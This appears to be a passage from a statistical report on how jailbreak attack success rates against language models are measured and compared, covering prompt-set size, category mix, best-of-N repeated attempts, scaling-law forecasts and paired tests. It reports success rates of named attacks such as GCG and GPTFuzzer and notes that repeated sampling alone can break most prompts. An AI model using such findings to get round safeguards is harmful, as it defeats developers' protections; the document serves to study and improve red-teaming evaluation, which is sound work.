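The eight-attack comparison by Nguyen and colleagues used only 50 prompts, which leaves its success rates uncertain. On Llama 2, under StrongREJECT's scoring instructions, the attack that uses layers of fiction succeeded on 15 prompts (30%, with a 95% interval of about 18% to 45%), and GCG succeeded on 9 (18%, with an interval of about 9% to 31%). Nguyen and colleagues do not claim that the differences they report are statistically significant. Pooling the results for three models gives 150 prompt-model pairs, but still only 50 different prompts.

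Beyer and colleagues face the same limit in their own experiments, which use the first 100 HarmBench prompts. Changing Llama 3.1's conversation template raised GCG's success rate from 77% to 85%. If the two results were independent, this gap would be about 1.4 times its standard error. In another experiment, correcting how GCG handled an invisible space character raised its success rate on Llama 2 from 63% to 91%. That gap is about five standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

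Small samples are good enough for effects of that size. If an attack succeeds on 50 prompts out of 50, the lower Clopper–Pearson bound on its true success rate is 92.9%. Beyer and colleagues accept this argument for small sets, and add that such sets let researchers with little computing power test new ideas. A carefully chosen subset can also be more informative than a random one of the same size.

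### Reanalysing a published defence

To show that the problem affects prominent results, Beyer and colleagues reexamined a 2024 paper by Guan and colleagues at OpenAI. The paper was on deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about safety rules before it answers. It reported that models such as o1 gave harmful answers less often than existing models and refused fewer harmless requests.

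Beyer and colleagues compared o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two public sets, StrongREJECT and XSTest. XSTest tests whether a model answers 250 harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as a question about stabbing a balloon. The published chart gave no counts, so Beyer and colleagues estimated the counts by counting pixels. The p-value is the chance of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the models were equally good.

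| Test | o1 correct | Claude 3.5 Sonnet correct | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, automated judge | 274 of 313 (87.5%) | 247 of 313 (78.9%) | 0.004 |
| XSTest | 232 of 250 (92.8%) | 222 of 250 (88.8%) | 0.12 |

On the public sets, o1's advantage is statistically significant for harmful requests but not for harmless ones, so these sets alone don't establish the claim that o1 is better on both. They don't refute it either, because the 95% interval for the XSTest gap runs from about 1 point in Claude's favour to 9 points in o1's. Guan and colleagues also had results from larger internal sets, and Beyer and colleagues consider the overall finding sound.

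When people checked the StrongREJECT responses, the safety scores were 92% for o1 and 90% for Claude, and the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.38). The automated judge had understated Claude's safety by 11 points and o1's by about 4.5, an error that a larger set of prompts would not have corrected.

All these tests treat the two models' results as independent, although both models answered the same prompts. A test that paired the results by prompt could give different p-values.

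### Running again and drawing new prompts

When someone repeats an experiment, the success rate can change because the same prompts give different results from run to run, or because a different set of prompts makes the model easier or harder to jailbreak.

Let p_i be the attack's success probability on prompt i, p̄ its average over the population and V its variance from prompt to prompt. If a team runs the same n prompts R times and averages the results, then

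Var(ASR) = V ÷ n + (p̄(1 − p̄) − V) ÷ (nR).

The first term comes from the choice of prompts and the second from randomness between runs, so more runs shrink only the second. For a single run, the terms add up to the binomial variance, p̄(1 − p̄) ÷ n, so a binomial interval already covers both sources of variation. The formula assumes that results for different prompts are independent within a run.

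Two extreme cases with 100 prompts and an average success rate of 60% show the difference.

| | Every prompt succeeds 60% of the time | 60% of prompts always succeed, the rest never |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation between runs on the same prompts | 4.9 points | 0 |
| Standard deviation from drawing new prompts | 0 | 4.9 points |
| Standard error of a three-run average | 2.8 points | 4.9 points |

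In the right-hand case, a team could repeat the experiment a hundred times and report 60.0 ± 0.0%, but a new sample of 100 prompts could easily give 55% or 65%.

Hong, Feng and colleagues (2025) give a published example in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences that includes its own experiments. In the 2026 revision, they ran part of the experiment three times on the same 100 prompts. For the model Qwen3-8B with the SmoothLLM defence, they report a success rate of 60.7 ± 4.2%. They don't say what the ± means, but it is consistent with a standard deviation over runs, since rates of 56%, 62% and 64% would give these figures.

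The 4.2 therefore measures variation between runs, and three runs are too few to estimate that well. It leaves out the uncertainty from testing these 100 prompts rather than another 100. If the prompts were a random sample, the 95% margin of error for the three-run average would be between 5.5 and 9.6 points, depending on how much success varies across prompts. In the same test, the GPTFuzzer attack scored 100.0 ± 0.0% on Llama 3.1. Even if every run succeeded on all 100 prompts, the attack could still fail on up to 3.6% of the population of prompts.

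Other figures in the same paper measure other kinds of variation.

| Reported figure | What varies | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 60.7 ± 4.2% for Qwen3-8B with SmoothLLM | Three runs | The 100 prompts |
| 4.7 ± 10.2% for GPT-5.2 with no defence | 16 attacks | The 100 prompts, one run |
| 1.3-point reduction from the GradSafe defence, interval 0.4 to 2.2 | Prompts, resampled 10,000 times | Models, attacks and recorded results |

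The ± on GPT-5.2's 4.7% average shows how much success rates varied between attacks, not the average's margin of error. It is larger than the average because most of the attacks almost never worked on GPT-5.2, while GPTFuzzer succeeded 41.8% of the time. Only the GradSafe interval accounts for how the result might change with different prompts, because Hong and colleagues calculated it by resampling the prompts.

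Resampling still treats the 100 prompts as if they were a random sample. Hong and colleagues took 100 prompts each from HarmBench, JailbreakBench and AIR-Bench (a set organised by risks named in laws and company policies). They ranked the 300 by how often 29 models complied without an attack, then kept the top 50 and the bottom 50. One half contains 29 prompts from JailbreakBench, 19 from HarmBench and only 2 from AIR-Bench. The other contains 8 from JailbreakBench, 8 from HarmBench and 34 from AIR-Bench. Selecting by compliance also changed the mix of sources in each half, and any selection rule related to a prompt's source or topic can have this effect.

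(The labels on the two halves may be the wrong way round. The half dominated by AIR-Bench is supposed to have the lower baseline compliance, but in the 2025 version of the paper most models complied more often with AIR-Bench than with the other sets.)

### How the mix can reverse a comparison

When two studies test different attacks on the same model, comparing their results can produce the wrong ranking, even with very large samples. For example, attack A could be better than attack B at getting help with both malware and misinformation, but have a lower overall success rate because the two studies use different mixes of these prompts.

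| | Malware | Misinformation | Share of malware prompts | Measured ASR | ASR with an equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 30% | 80% | 80% | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Attack B | 20% | 70% | 20% | 0.60 | 0.45 |

Attack B looks 20 points stronger because its study used mostly misinformation prompts, on which both attacks do well. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a difference that holds within every group can reverse when the groups are combined.

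Direct standardisation corrects for the mix. Epidemiologists use it to compare death rates in places with different age structures. If r_k is an attack's success rate in category k, and w_k is the weight of that category in a chosen standard mix, then

standardised ASR = Σ w_k r_k, with Σ w_k = 1.

The weights must be the same for both attacks. If each category has a weight of 0.5, attack A gets 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.55 and attack B gets 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.45, so attack A's real advantage is 10 points. The difference in mix lowers attack A's measured rate by 30 points relative to attack B's, so attack A appears 20 points worse.

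Standardising removes the error caused by the mix of categories but not the sampling error. If each study had 100 prompts, the standard error of each standardised rate would be 5.2 points, compared with 4.5 for the original rate with the mix held fixed. The standardised rate has the larger error because the 20 prompts in the smaller category carry half the weight. The 10-point gap has a standard error of 7.3 points, so two studies of this size would often fail to detect it.

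### The same reversal with published rates

Real rates differ enough between prompt sets for this to happen. In their 2025 version, Hong and colleagues sent 100 plain requests from each of their three sources to a range of models, with no attack. The table uses their compliance rates for two Llama models, averaged over seven judges, but the mixes are invented.

| Model | HarmBench | AIR-Bench | Mix in the imagined study | Measured rate | Equal mix |
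|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.6% | 65.1% | 80% HarmBench, 20% AIR-Bench | 43.9% | 51.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28.7% | 54.7% | 20% HarmBench, 80% AIR-Bench | 49.5% | 41.7% |

Llama 3.2's compliance rate was about ten points lower on both sets, but it would look less safe if its study drew mainly on AIR-Bench. This comparison uses sources in place of harm categories. Each source covers several kinds of harm, so weighting the sources equally might still leave the harms out of balance.

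If one attack is stronger than another in every category, it ranks higher whatever weights are applied to both. Otherwise, the ranking can depend on the weights. On Llama 3.1 in JailbreakRadar, for example, LAA beat translation into Zulu overall (55% against 21%) but did worse on the terrorism prompts (0% against 40%). Outside the terrorism category, the rates are about 59% for LAA and 20% for Zulu, so Zulu translation would rank higher overall only if terrorism had more than about 49% of the total weight. A reader who cares mainly about terrorism could reasonably choose such weights, but the category has only ten prompts, and four successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 12% to 74%.

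The public sets divide their prompts in quite different ways.

| Set | Division of prompts | Resulting weights |
|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench | 44 categories, 10 prompts each | 2.3% per category |
| JailbreakRadar | 16 categories, 10 each | 6.3% per category |
| MLCommons | 11 categories, 24 each | 9.1% per category |
| JailbreakBench | 10 categories, 10 each | 10% per category |
| StrongREJECT | 6 categories, about 52 each on average | About 17% per category on average |
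| HarmBench, text only | 200 standard, 100 contextual, 100 copyright | 50%, 25% and 25% |
| AdvBench | No fixed quotas | 4.6% for bombs alone |

Giving every category the same number of prompts prevents accidental imbalance, but each topic's weight still depends on how the categories are divided. In a set with ten equal categories, splitting "cybercrime" into three would raise its share of the total from 10% to 25%, even though cybercrime matters no more than before. HarmBench's three types describe the form of a request more than its harm, and researchers often leave out one or two of them, which can change the measured success rate. Adding the contextual requests to the standard ones would raise GCG's success rate on Llama 2 from 34.5% to 42.3%.

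A standardised comparison needs the number of prompts and the success rate in every category, but many papers give only the total. Standardisation also can't supply a rate for a category with no prompts. For tests of defences, Hong and colleagues recommend sampling attack prompts as evenly as possible across sources, then reporting each source separately along with the unweighted average. That average, which is direct standardisation with equal weights, keeps the largest source in their collection from dominating the result, but it also gives a source with a handful of odd prompts as much weight as one with thousands.

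### Choosing the subset after seeing the results

Choosing prompts after seeing some results can turn sampling error into bias. Suppose a new attack and an older one both succeed half the time, independently, and the authors can choose among ten separate subsets of 50 prompts. On any one subset, the new attack's lead averages zero, with a standard deviation of 10 points. On the subset most favourable to it, the expected lead is about 15 points. There is roughly a 22% chance that at least one subset shows a statistically significant lead for the new attack.

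Picking individual prompts can skew the comparison even more. Among 500 prompts, the new attack would succeed on about 125 where the old one failed. On any 50 of those, the new attack would have a success rate of 100% and the old one 0%, even though the two attacks are equally strong.

Authors can bias a subset towards their new attack without being dishonest. They may look through the attack's failures, find prompts that seem vague or out of scope, and remove them for good reasons. If nobody checks its successes, or the older attack's failures, with the same care, the list shifts in favour of the new attack. The same can happen when authors stop adding prompts once the result looks convincing. Readers can't detect any of this if they are told only that the test used 50 prompts from AdvBench.

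Direct evidence that jailbreak researchers choose favourable subsets is hard to find, because they rarely publish the subsets they tried and dropped. Choosing the best attack settings has a similar effect. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 36 variants of one attack against the model Mistral-7B on 100 HarmBench prompts. The best variant succeeded on 81%, about five times the average for all 36. However, an attacker can keep using the best settings once they are known, but gains no such advantage from a favourable subset, because they cannot choose which harmful requests will be easy.

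Fixing the subset before anyone runs the attack removes this freedom. Nguyen and colleagues reused the 50 prompts from the PAIR paper, so they could not have picked prompts to suit one of their eight attacks. Hong and colleagues chose their 100 prompts using only plain requests, not attack or defence results. Neither list was tailored to the methods the papers compare, though both may be unrepresentative. An advance random draw would also work, provided researchers publish the prompts and the random seed and don't try several seeds.

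Even with fixed subsets, authors can choose whichever public one suits their method, and developers who test on the same 50 prompts for years will gradually tune their attacks and defences to them. Beyer and colleagues propose that every new prompt set include a small development subset for quick experiments, and that papers base their main claims on the full set. They also want separate prompts for training defences, and fresh test sets at regular intervals, perhaps every quarter. They warn that reviewers may start to accept results from the development subset as sufficient, in which case few authors would run the full test.

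## Repeated attempts and prompts of unequal difficulty

When each prompt is tried only once, the expected ASR on a list depends only on the average of its prompts' success probabilities. This is no longer true when an attacker can try again. Someone who wants a harmful answer can send a hundred variations of the same request and needs only one to work. Many papers therefore report the ASR at N, the share of base prompts on which at least one of N attempts succeeds.

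Suppose each attempt on prompt i succeeds with probability p_i, independently of the other attempts. All N attempts fail with probability (1 − p_i)^N, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p_i)^N. The average over a list of n prompts is

ASR at N = (1/n) Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^N].

With one attempt, this is the average of the p_i, but with more it depends on how the p_i are distributed. The three lists below all have a single-attempt rate of 0.10. The middle one follows the Beta distribution from the section on filtering, with parameters 0.5 and 4.5.

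| List | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt succeeds 10% of the time | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.995 | 1.00 |
| Beta distribution, most prompts near zero | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| A tenth always succeed, the rest never | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

For a given average single-attempt success rate, the ASR at N is highest when all prompts are equally hard, because extra attempts add nothing on a prompt that always succeeds but help a lot on one that succeeds 2% of the time if N is fifty.

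### Comparing one attempt with many

The mismatch in responses per prompt mentioned at the start of the report comes from an earlier paper that Chouldechova and colleagues examined. That paper reported success rates on Llama 2 13B of 89% for its own attack, based on 392 responses per prompt, and 31% for GCG, based on one. A prompt that succeeds on only 1% of attempts has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392, so the two figures don't show which attack is better.

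The earlier paper's attack worked by changing the settings that control how randomly a model picks its words, such as the temperature. To test whether the settings mattered, Chouldechova and colleagues collected 49 responses to each of the same 100 prompts under each of 49 settings, from two sizes of Llama 2. The single-attempt success rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but the success rate over 49 attempts rose as the settings became more random.

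At a low temperature, a model gives much the same response each time, so a prompt tends to work almost always or almost never. At a higher temperature, many prompts became less likely to succeed on a given attempt, while others moved from practically zero to slightly above it. These changes roughly cancelled in the single-attempt average, but not over 49 attempts. Raising a prompt's success rate per attempt from 0% to 3% adds 78 percentage points to its chance of succeeding at least once in 49 attempts, while lowering another's from 90% to 87% has almost no effect.

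Repetition alone can therefore look like a strong attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 JailbreakRadar prompts to Llama 2 7B with no jailbreak at all, 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of them got at least one response that the judge counted as a success. Chu and colleagues had reported a baseline of 31% for this model, from one response per prompt, and 88% for their best jailbreak, which had about 50 attempts. The judges differed, so the 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable. But much of the apparent gain over the baseline could have come from the extra attempts. (Many of these prompts were also borderline or harmless, which makes them easy to break by repetition.)

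### Forecasting from a small number of attempts

A researcher who has recorded the outcomes of b attempts on a prompt can estimate the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds, for any N up to b. The estimate is the share of all possible sets of N recorded attempts that contain at least one success. Estimating this chance for a larger N requires an assumption about the prompts.

The simplest forecast replaces p_i in the formula with the observed rate s/b. This treats a prompt with no successes in 100 attempts as unbreakable, although its true success probability could be as high as 3%. The resulting forecasts are usually too low.

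Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, instead assume that the p_i follow a Beta distribution with parameters α and β. The number of successes on a prompt then follows a Beta-binomial distribution, and averaging (1 − p)^N over the Beta curve gives

ASR at N = 1 − [Γ(α + β) × Γ(β + N)] ÷ [Γ(β) × Γ(α + β + N)],

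where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large N this is close to 1 − C × N^(−α), with C = Γ(α + β) ÷ Γ(β). The method has three steps:

1. Make n attempts on every prompt and count the successes.
2. Find the α and β that make these counts most probable under the Beta-binomial distribution. A count of 0 out of 100 then suggests a low success probability, but not necessarily zero.
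3. Start from the measured ASR at n and extend it with ASR at N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR at n) × (n/N)^α.

For example, if the ASR at 100 attempts is 80% and α is 0.5, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.2 × 0.1^0.5, or about 94%. With an α of 0.2 it is only 87%. A larger α means that the remaining prompts give way faster. (The paper contains a remark to the opposite effect, which contradicts its own formula.)

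Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 HarmBench prompts with three attacks, two models and two judges, which makes 12 combinations. They made 10,000 attempts per prompt to get a reliable reference value, then forecast the ASR at 1,000 attempts from only 100. The mean error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simple forecast. The table shows four of the combinations, all with the HarmBench classifier as judge. Its single-attempt rates are the means of the fitted Beta distributions, α ÷ (α + β).

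| Attack and model | Single-attempt rate | Fitted α | Measured ASR at 1,000 | Simple forecast | Beta-binomial forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM on GPT-4.1 mini | 27% | 0.16 | 75.2% | 63.4% | 74.3% |
| Text augmentation on GPT-4.1 mini | 15% | 0.37 | 92.6% | 77.2% | 89.4% |
| Jailbreak-R1 on Llama 3.1 8B | 10% | 0.64 | 98.7% | 86.5% | 96.4% |
| Text augmentation on Llama 3.1 8B | 5% | 0.81 | 97.6% | 81.1% | 96.4% |

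The combination with the highest single-attempt success rate has the lowest rate at 1,000 attempts. On GPT-4.1 mini, text augmentation overtakes ADV-LLM by the 15th attempt. So the ranking of attacks can depend on the number of attempts even when the prompts, model and judge stay the same.

The Beta distribution passed a goodness-of-fit test in 9 of the 12 combinations. In the other three, more prompts than expected had success rates close to 0 or 1, though the forecasts were still fairly accurate. Feng and colleagues warn that α and β may change with the set of prompts, as well as with the attack, model and judge. Cutting the list from 159 prompts to 80 raised the mean error from 1.7 to 2.1 points, but the smaller list came from the same pool, so this doesn't test the effect of filtering the prompts.

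*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed a Beta-binomial forecast. It also changed how attempts are divided among prompts, always making the next attempt on the prompt with the fewest successes so far. In a thousand attempts, a prompt is almost certain to succeed at least once whether its success rate is 25% or 75%, but it is much more likely to do so at a rate of 0.1% than at 0.01%.

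Kazdan and colleagues also explain why forecasts are poor when made with a common alternative, fitting a straight line to the results on logarithmic axes. The points used to fit the line all come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and some are much less certain than others. Such lines sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that the Beta-binomial forecast can also be wrong, even with unlimited attempts, if the prompts' success rates don't follow a Beta distribution. Both methods assume that attempts are independent, so neither covers attacks that use failed attempts to improve later ones.

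### Prompts that may never break

Under any Beta distribution, the ASR at N approaches 100% as N grows, because every prompt has some chance of success. Feng and colleagues describe an extension for lists where a share π of the prompts has a success probability of exactly zero (a point mass at zero) and the rest follow a Beta distribution. The ASR then levels off at 1 − π.

*Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one defence stopped 95.6% of single attempts and, when each of 100 prompts was tried 100 times, failed at least once on only 10 of them. Another stopped 99.8% of single attempts but failed on 12 prompts. If the first defence had let through 4.4% of attempts on every prompt, it would have failed on about 99 of the 100. Its failures must have been concentrated on a few prompts, with attack success rates at or near zero on the others.

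It is hard to tell whether a prompt's success probability is exactly zero or just close to zero. A prompt that resists 10,000 attempts could still have a success probability of up to 0.03%, and at that rate it would almost certainly break within 100,000. A model with a point mass at zero and one without can therefore fit the same data about equally well but give very different forecasts.

### The dispute over power laws

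For a single prompt, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially, since each attempt multiplies it by 1 − p_i. In earlier experiments, the share of unbroken prompts in a whole list fell more slowly, roughly as a power law, N^(−b), in which ten times as many attempts always cut the share by the same factor.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, showed how repeated attempts can produce a power law across a list of prompts even though each prompt's chance of remaining unbroken falls exponentially. Easy prompts break first, so further progress increasingly depends on prompts with a tiny probability of success per attempt, p. Under mild conditions, a power law with exponent b appears if and only if the density of prompts near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b − 1). A Beta distribution has this shape, with b equal to its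 parameter α. Data from 159 HarmBench prompts fitted this explanation. For several models, many prompts had success probabilities near zero, and the results followed a power law. On Llama 3 8B, the attack broke every prompt within its budget of attempts, and the success rate rose faster than any power law.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the exponent keeps rising with N rather than staying fixed, because the logarithms of the success probabilities follow a bell curve, which leaves fewer prompts near zero than a Beta distribution with a small α does. Biroli made 10,000 attempts on each of 400 AdvBench prompts with two small Qwen models. On the larger model, the exponent rose from 0.33 at 30 attempts to 0.89 at 3,000 under one judge, and from 0.13 to 0.65 under the HarmBench classifier. No single prompt made up more than half of the unbroken share in this range, so one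 very hard prompt can't explain the rise.

Biroli also compared forecasts for up to 10,000 attempts, all fitted on at most 100 variants of each prompt. Depending on the model and judge, the bell-curve model's estimate of the share of prompts still unbroken was typically off by a factor of 1.04 to 1.23, and the Beta model's by a factor of 1.25 to 1.94.

The two sides differ less than they seem to. They use the same formula for the ASR at N but disagree about the distribution of p near zero, where data are scarcest. Over a tenfold range of N, a slowly rising exponent looks much like a constant one, which may be why the Beta model did well between 100 and 1,000 attempts. Its remaining errors were mostly underestimates, as expected if the true exponent were rising. Biroli's evidence is stronger for very long runs, but those runs used small open models and an artificial kind of noise that requires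 access to the model's internals. Feng and colleagues tested text-based attacks, including on a commercial model, and Biroli's results have yet to be repeated on such systems.

### When the hardest prompt takes over

A second disagreement is about whether growth can become exponential. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report that adding injected adversarial text changes the growth of the success rate from polynomial, as in a power law, to exponential. Biroli thinks that such a change can come from the length of the prompt list. The unbroken share of a list is

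(1/n) Σ (1 − p_i)^N.

As N grows, the terms for easier prompts become negligible one by one, until only the hardest prompt's term matters. The unbroken share is then about (1 − p_min)^N ÷ n, where p_min is the lowest success probability on the list. This share falls exponentially with N, however difficulty is distributed in the wider population of prompts.

Biroli checked this by drawing random subsets of the 400 prompts. Each subset followed the general curve until its hardest prompt began to dominate the result, which happened later in larger subsets. A real change in how the attack works would not depend on the number of prompts.

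This is good evidence about Biroli's data, but it doesn't prove that the change Halder and colleagues report has the same cause. An attack that raises the success rate on every prompt well above zero would produce fast growth on a list of any length, as apparently happened with Llama 3 8B. Running their attack on progressively longer lists would help distinguish the two explanations.

Judge errors make the hardest prompts even harder to study. On the 20 hardest prompts for the smaller Qwen model, Biroli's main judge flagged about 1.4% of responses as harmful. Biroli labelled a sample of 97 responses that only this judge had flagged, and 2 were harmful. At a false positive rate of 1.4%, a prompt that never produces a harmful response has a 76% chance of at least one false success in 100 attempts. With a judge like this, the ASR at N would approach 100% as N grows, even against a perfectly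 safe model.

### How a few prompts change a long-run forecast

Suppose a list has 95 prompts that each succeed 10% of the time, and someone adds five very resistant ones.

| List | Single-attempt rate | ASR at 1,000 | Attempts needed to break 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 ordinary prompts | 10.0% | 100% | 44 |
| Plus five that succeed once in 10,000 attempts | 9.5% | 95.5% | about 16,100 |
| Plus five that never succeed | 9.5% | 95.0% | never |

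The additions lower the single-attempt rate by half a percentage point, too little to notice in a test of 100 prompts. But they raise the number of attempts needed to succeed on 99% of the prompts from 44 to thousands, or make reaching 99% impossible.

Dropping resistant prompts raises the measured success rate, by more percentage points after many attempts than after one. When Biroli counted only responses that two judges both flagged, 39 of the 400 prompts never succeeded on the smaller Qwen model in 10,000 attempts. Leaving them out would raise the single-attempt success rate from 0.13% to 0.14% and the rate after 10,000 attempts from 90% to 100%. On Llama 3.1 8B, an analysis that excluded prompts that rarely succeeded kept 80 of 100 and estimated a typical success probability of about 13% per attempt, compared with 6% when Biroli used all the prompts.

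The effect of the filters described earlier therefore depends on the number of attempts. A refusal filter removes mostly easy prompts, which can lower the single-attempt rate a good deal but hardly changes the rate at 1,000 attempts, since those prompts would have broken by then anyway. A filter that keeps only prompts on which an attack has succeeded removes the resistant ones, which provide most of the information about success rates over many attempts. If each prompt was tried only a few times, the filter also keeps some that broke by luck, so the success rate on the kept prompts will fall on fresh attempts because of the regression to the mean described earlier.

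Keeping every unbroken prompt can also be a mistake. Some may be unanswerable, like the DAN question about unlisted symptoms, and under a strict judge these would make a model look as if it could resist any number of attempts. Someone needs to read the unbroken prompts before treating them as evidence of safety.

Even a carefully checked list may contain too few hard prompts. If 1% of requests in the target population are very resistant, a random list of 100 has a 37% chance of including none of them. The forecast would then approach 100% even though the true limit might be 99%, and more attempts on the same 100 prompts would not reveal the error.

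## Comparing attacks and defences on the same prompts

Researchers sometimes accept that a prompt list may be too easy or too hard but argue that this doesn't matter for comparisons. They reason that if two attacks are tested on the same list, any bias shifts both success rates equally, so the gap between them is still right.

The selection formula from the start of the report shows when this holds. Write it once for attack A and once for attack B, then subtract:

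bias in the measured gap ≈ Cov(π, p_A − p_B) ÷ mean(π),

where π is a prompt's inclusion probability and p_A and p_B are the two attacks' success probabilities on it. If attack A's lead is the same on every prompt, the covariance is zero and the bias cancels, however uneven the selection. It also cancels if the lead varies from prompt to prompt in a way unrelated to selection. In all other cases some bias remains. Statisticians say that methods and prompts interact when the gap between two methods depends on the prompt.

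Suppose attack X succeeds on 90% of requests for instructions and 20% of requests to write a text, such as a threatening letter. Attack Y succeeds on 50% of each.

| Share of how-to requests | Attack X | Attack Y | X's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.76 | 0.50 | +26 points |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.50 | +5 points |
| 20% | 0.34 | 0.50 | −16 points |

Attack X has the higher success rate whenever how-to requests make up more than 43% of the list. Both attacks use the same prompts in every row, so this reversal doesn't require two studies with different prompt sets, unlike the one in the section on small subsets.

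Milder interactions change the size of an attack's lead but not which attack leads. Suppose attack A's odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are always four times attack B's. On prompts where B succeeds 50% of the time, A succeeds 80% of the time, a lead of 30 percentage points. On prompts where B succeeds 2% of the time, A succeeds 7.5% of the time, a lead of 5.5 points. On a list of hard prompts, A's advantage would look small, but A would still rank first.

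### Attacks that trade places

The ranking of real attacks can change with the test prompts, as it did for LAA and GCG when Chu and colleagues tested them on Llama 3.1. The table groups the prompt categories by how often the model complied without an attack, and shows each attack's average success rate across the categories in each group.

| Baseline compliance on Llama 3.1 | Categories | LAA | GCG |
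|---|---|---|---|
| 60% to 100% | 6 | 97% | 76% |
| 40% | 2 | 55% | 35% |
| 0% to 10% | 8 | 24% | 31% |
| All | 16 | 55% | 48% |

LAA's overall lead comes from the categories in which the model often complies even without an attack, including the six that contain many harmless prompts. If the categories in the third row made up more than about three quarters of the list, GCG would rank above LAA. A refusal filter increases their share of the list.

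Each category has only ten prompts, so some of the variation is noise, and GCG's 7-point lead in the third row may be due to chance. But chance alone is unlikely to explain how much the gap between the two attacks varies by category. GCG beat LAA by 60% to 0% on malware, while LAA beat GCG by 100% to 33% on requests about bypassing safety filters. Across the 16 categories, the gap has a standard deviation of 31 points, compared with about 17 expected from chance alone.

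The average success rate can also stay almost the same while results on many individual prompts change. Hong and colleagues compared each model's responses to 100 plain requests with its responses to the same requests under attack. On five models they ran themselves, 16 attacks turned an average of 21.2% of responses from safe to harmful and 20.3% from harmful to safe, so the average rate of harmful responses rose only from 36.0% to 36.8%. They found cases where a model answered the plain request but couldn't interpret it once an attack had rewritten it as code or as a picture made of characters.

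The same 16 attacks would raise the rate of harmful responses by about 33 points on a list of prompts that these models refuse, but lower it by about 56 points on a list that they answer.

### What pairing does buy

Using the same prompts does reduce random error, often by a lot. For each prompt, take the difference d between the two attacks' results. The measured gap is the average of these differences, and its paired standard error is

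SE(gap) = s_d ÷ √n,

where s_d is the standard deviation of the differences and n the number of prompts. If every result is a plain success or failure, only the prompts on which the attacks disagree provide information about the gap. Let b be the number of prompts on which only attack A succeeds and c the number on which only attack B does. Then

gap = (b − c) ÷ n, and SE(gap) ≈ √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n.

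McNemar's test, the usual significance test for paired successes and failures, uses the same counts. Its statistic is (b − c)² ÷ (b + c), and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

How much pairing helps depends on whether the attacks succeed on the same prompts. Hong and colleagues ran ABJAttack, in which a helper model writes part of the attack prompt, on Qwen3-8B with several helpers. It succeeded on 44 of 100 prompts with GPT-4o mini as the helper and on 42 with GPT-5.2. The table compares the actual overlap between the two sets of successes with an invented case in which they share most of them.

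| Case | Shared successes | Disagreements | SE of the 2-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, high overlap | 40 | 4 and 2 | 2.4 points |
| Actual result | 18 | 26 and 24 | 7.1 points |
| Two separate random lists | – | – | 7.0 points |

If the two versions succeeded independently, they would share about 18 successes, so pairing had no benefit here. Part of the disagreement arose because each helper refused to write its part for some prompts (12 for GPT-4o mini and 14 for GPT-5.2). But the versions also disagreed on 41 of the 77 prompts where both helpers complied.

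Overlap can also determine whether a published result is significant. In the XSTest comparison that Beyer and colleagues reanalysed, o1 failed on 18 prompts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 28. This gap isn't significant if the results are independent. If o1 failed only on prompts where Claude also failed, the models disagreed on 10 prompts, all in o1's favour, and McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.002. If they never failed on the same prompt, they disagreed on 46, and the p-value is 0.14. Finding the actual overlap would take minutes with the response to each prompt, but it can't be done from the published totals.

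When comparing more than two methods, researchers often use a mixed-effects model or a bootstrap, and they can accidentally lose the pairing in either one. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* describes this mistake in an earlier draft. The mixed-effects model in that draft had a random effect for each question category but not for each question, so it ignored that all the language models had answered the same questions. Its results disagreed with those of the paired tests, and adding the missing term removed nearly all of the disagreement. A standard error close to the unpaired one is a warning sign when questions clearly differ in difficulty. In a bootstrap, each resample must use the same prompts for every method, as Hong and colleagues did.

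Testing methods on the same prompts removes only the difficulty that the methods share. The gap in success rate between methods also varies from prompt to prompt, and this variation stays in the standard error. If the variation is related to how the prompts were selected, it also biases the measured gap.

### Prompts as a random factor

A paired test can still give false confidence if it doesn't account for the prompts being a sample. In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark called this problem the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, and *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) applies the concept to claims about language models.

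In Clark's illustration, an experimenter picks some nouns and verbs at random, tests people on them, and finds significantly higher scores for nouns. A second experimenter picks other nouns and verbs and finds significantly higher scores for verbs. Both can be right about the words they used, but both wrongly treat the words as a fixed factor, as if the particular choice didn't matter. The words are a random factor because they are a sample from a much larger set.

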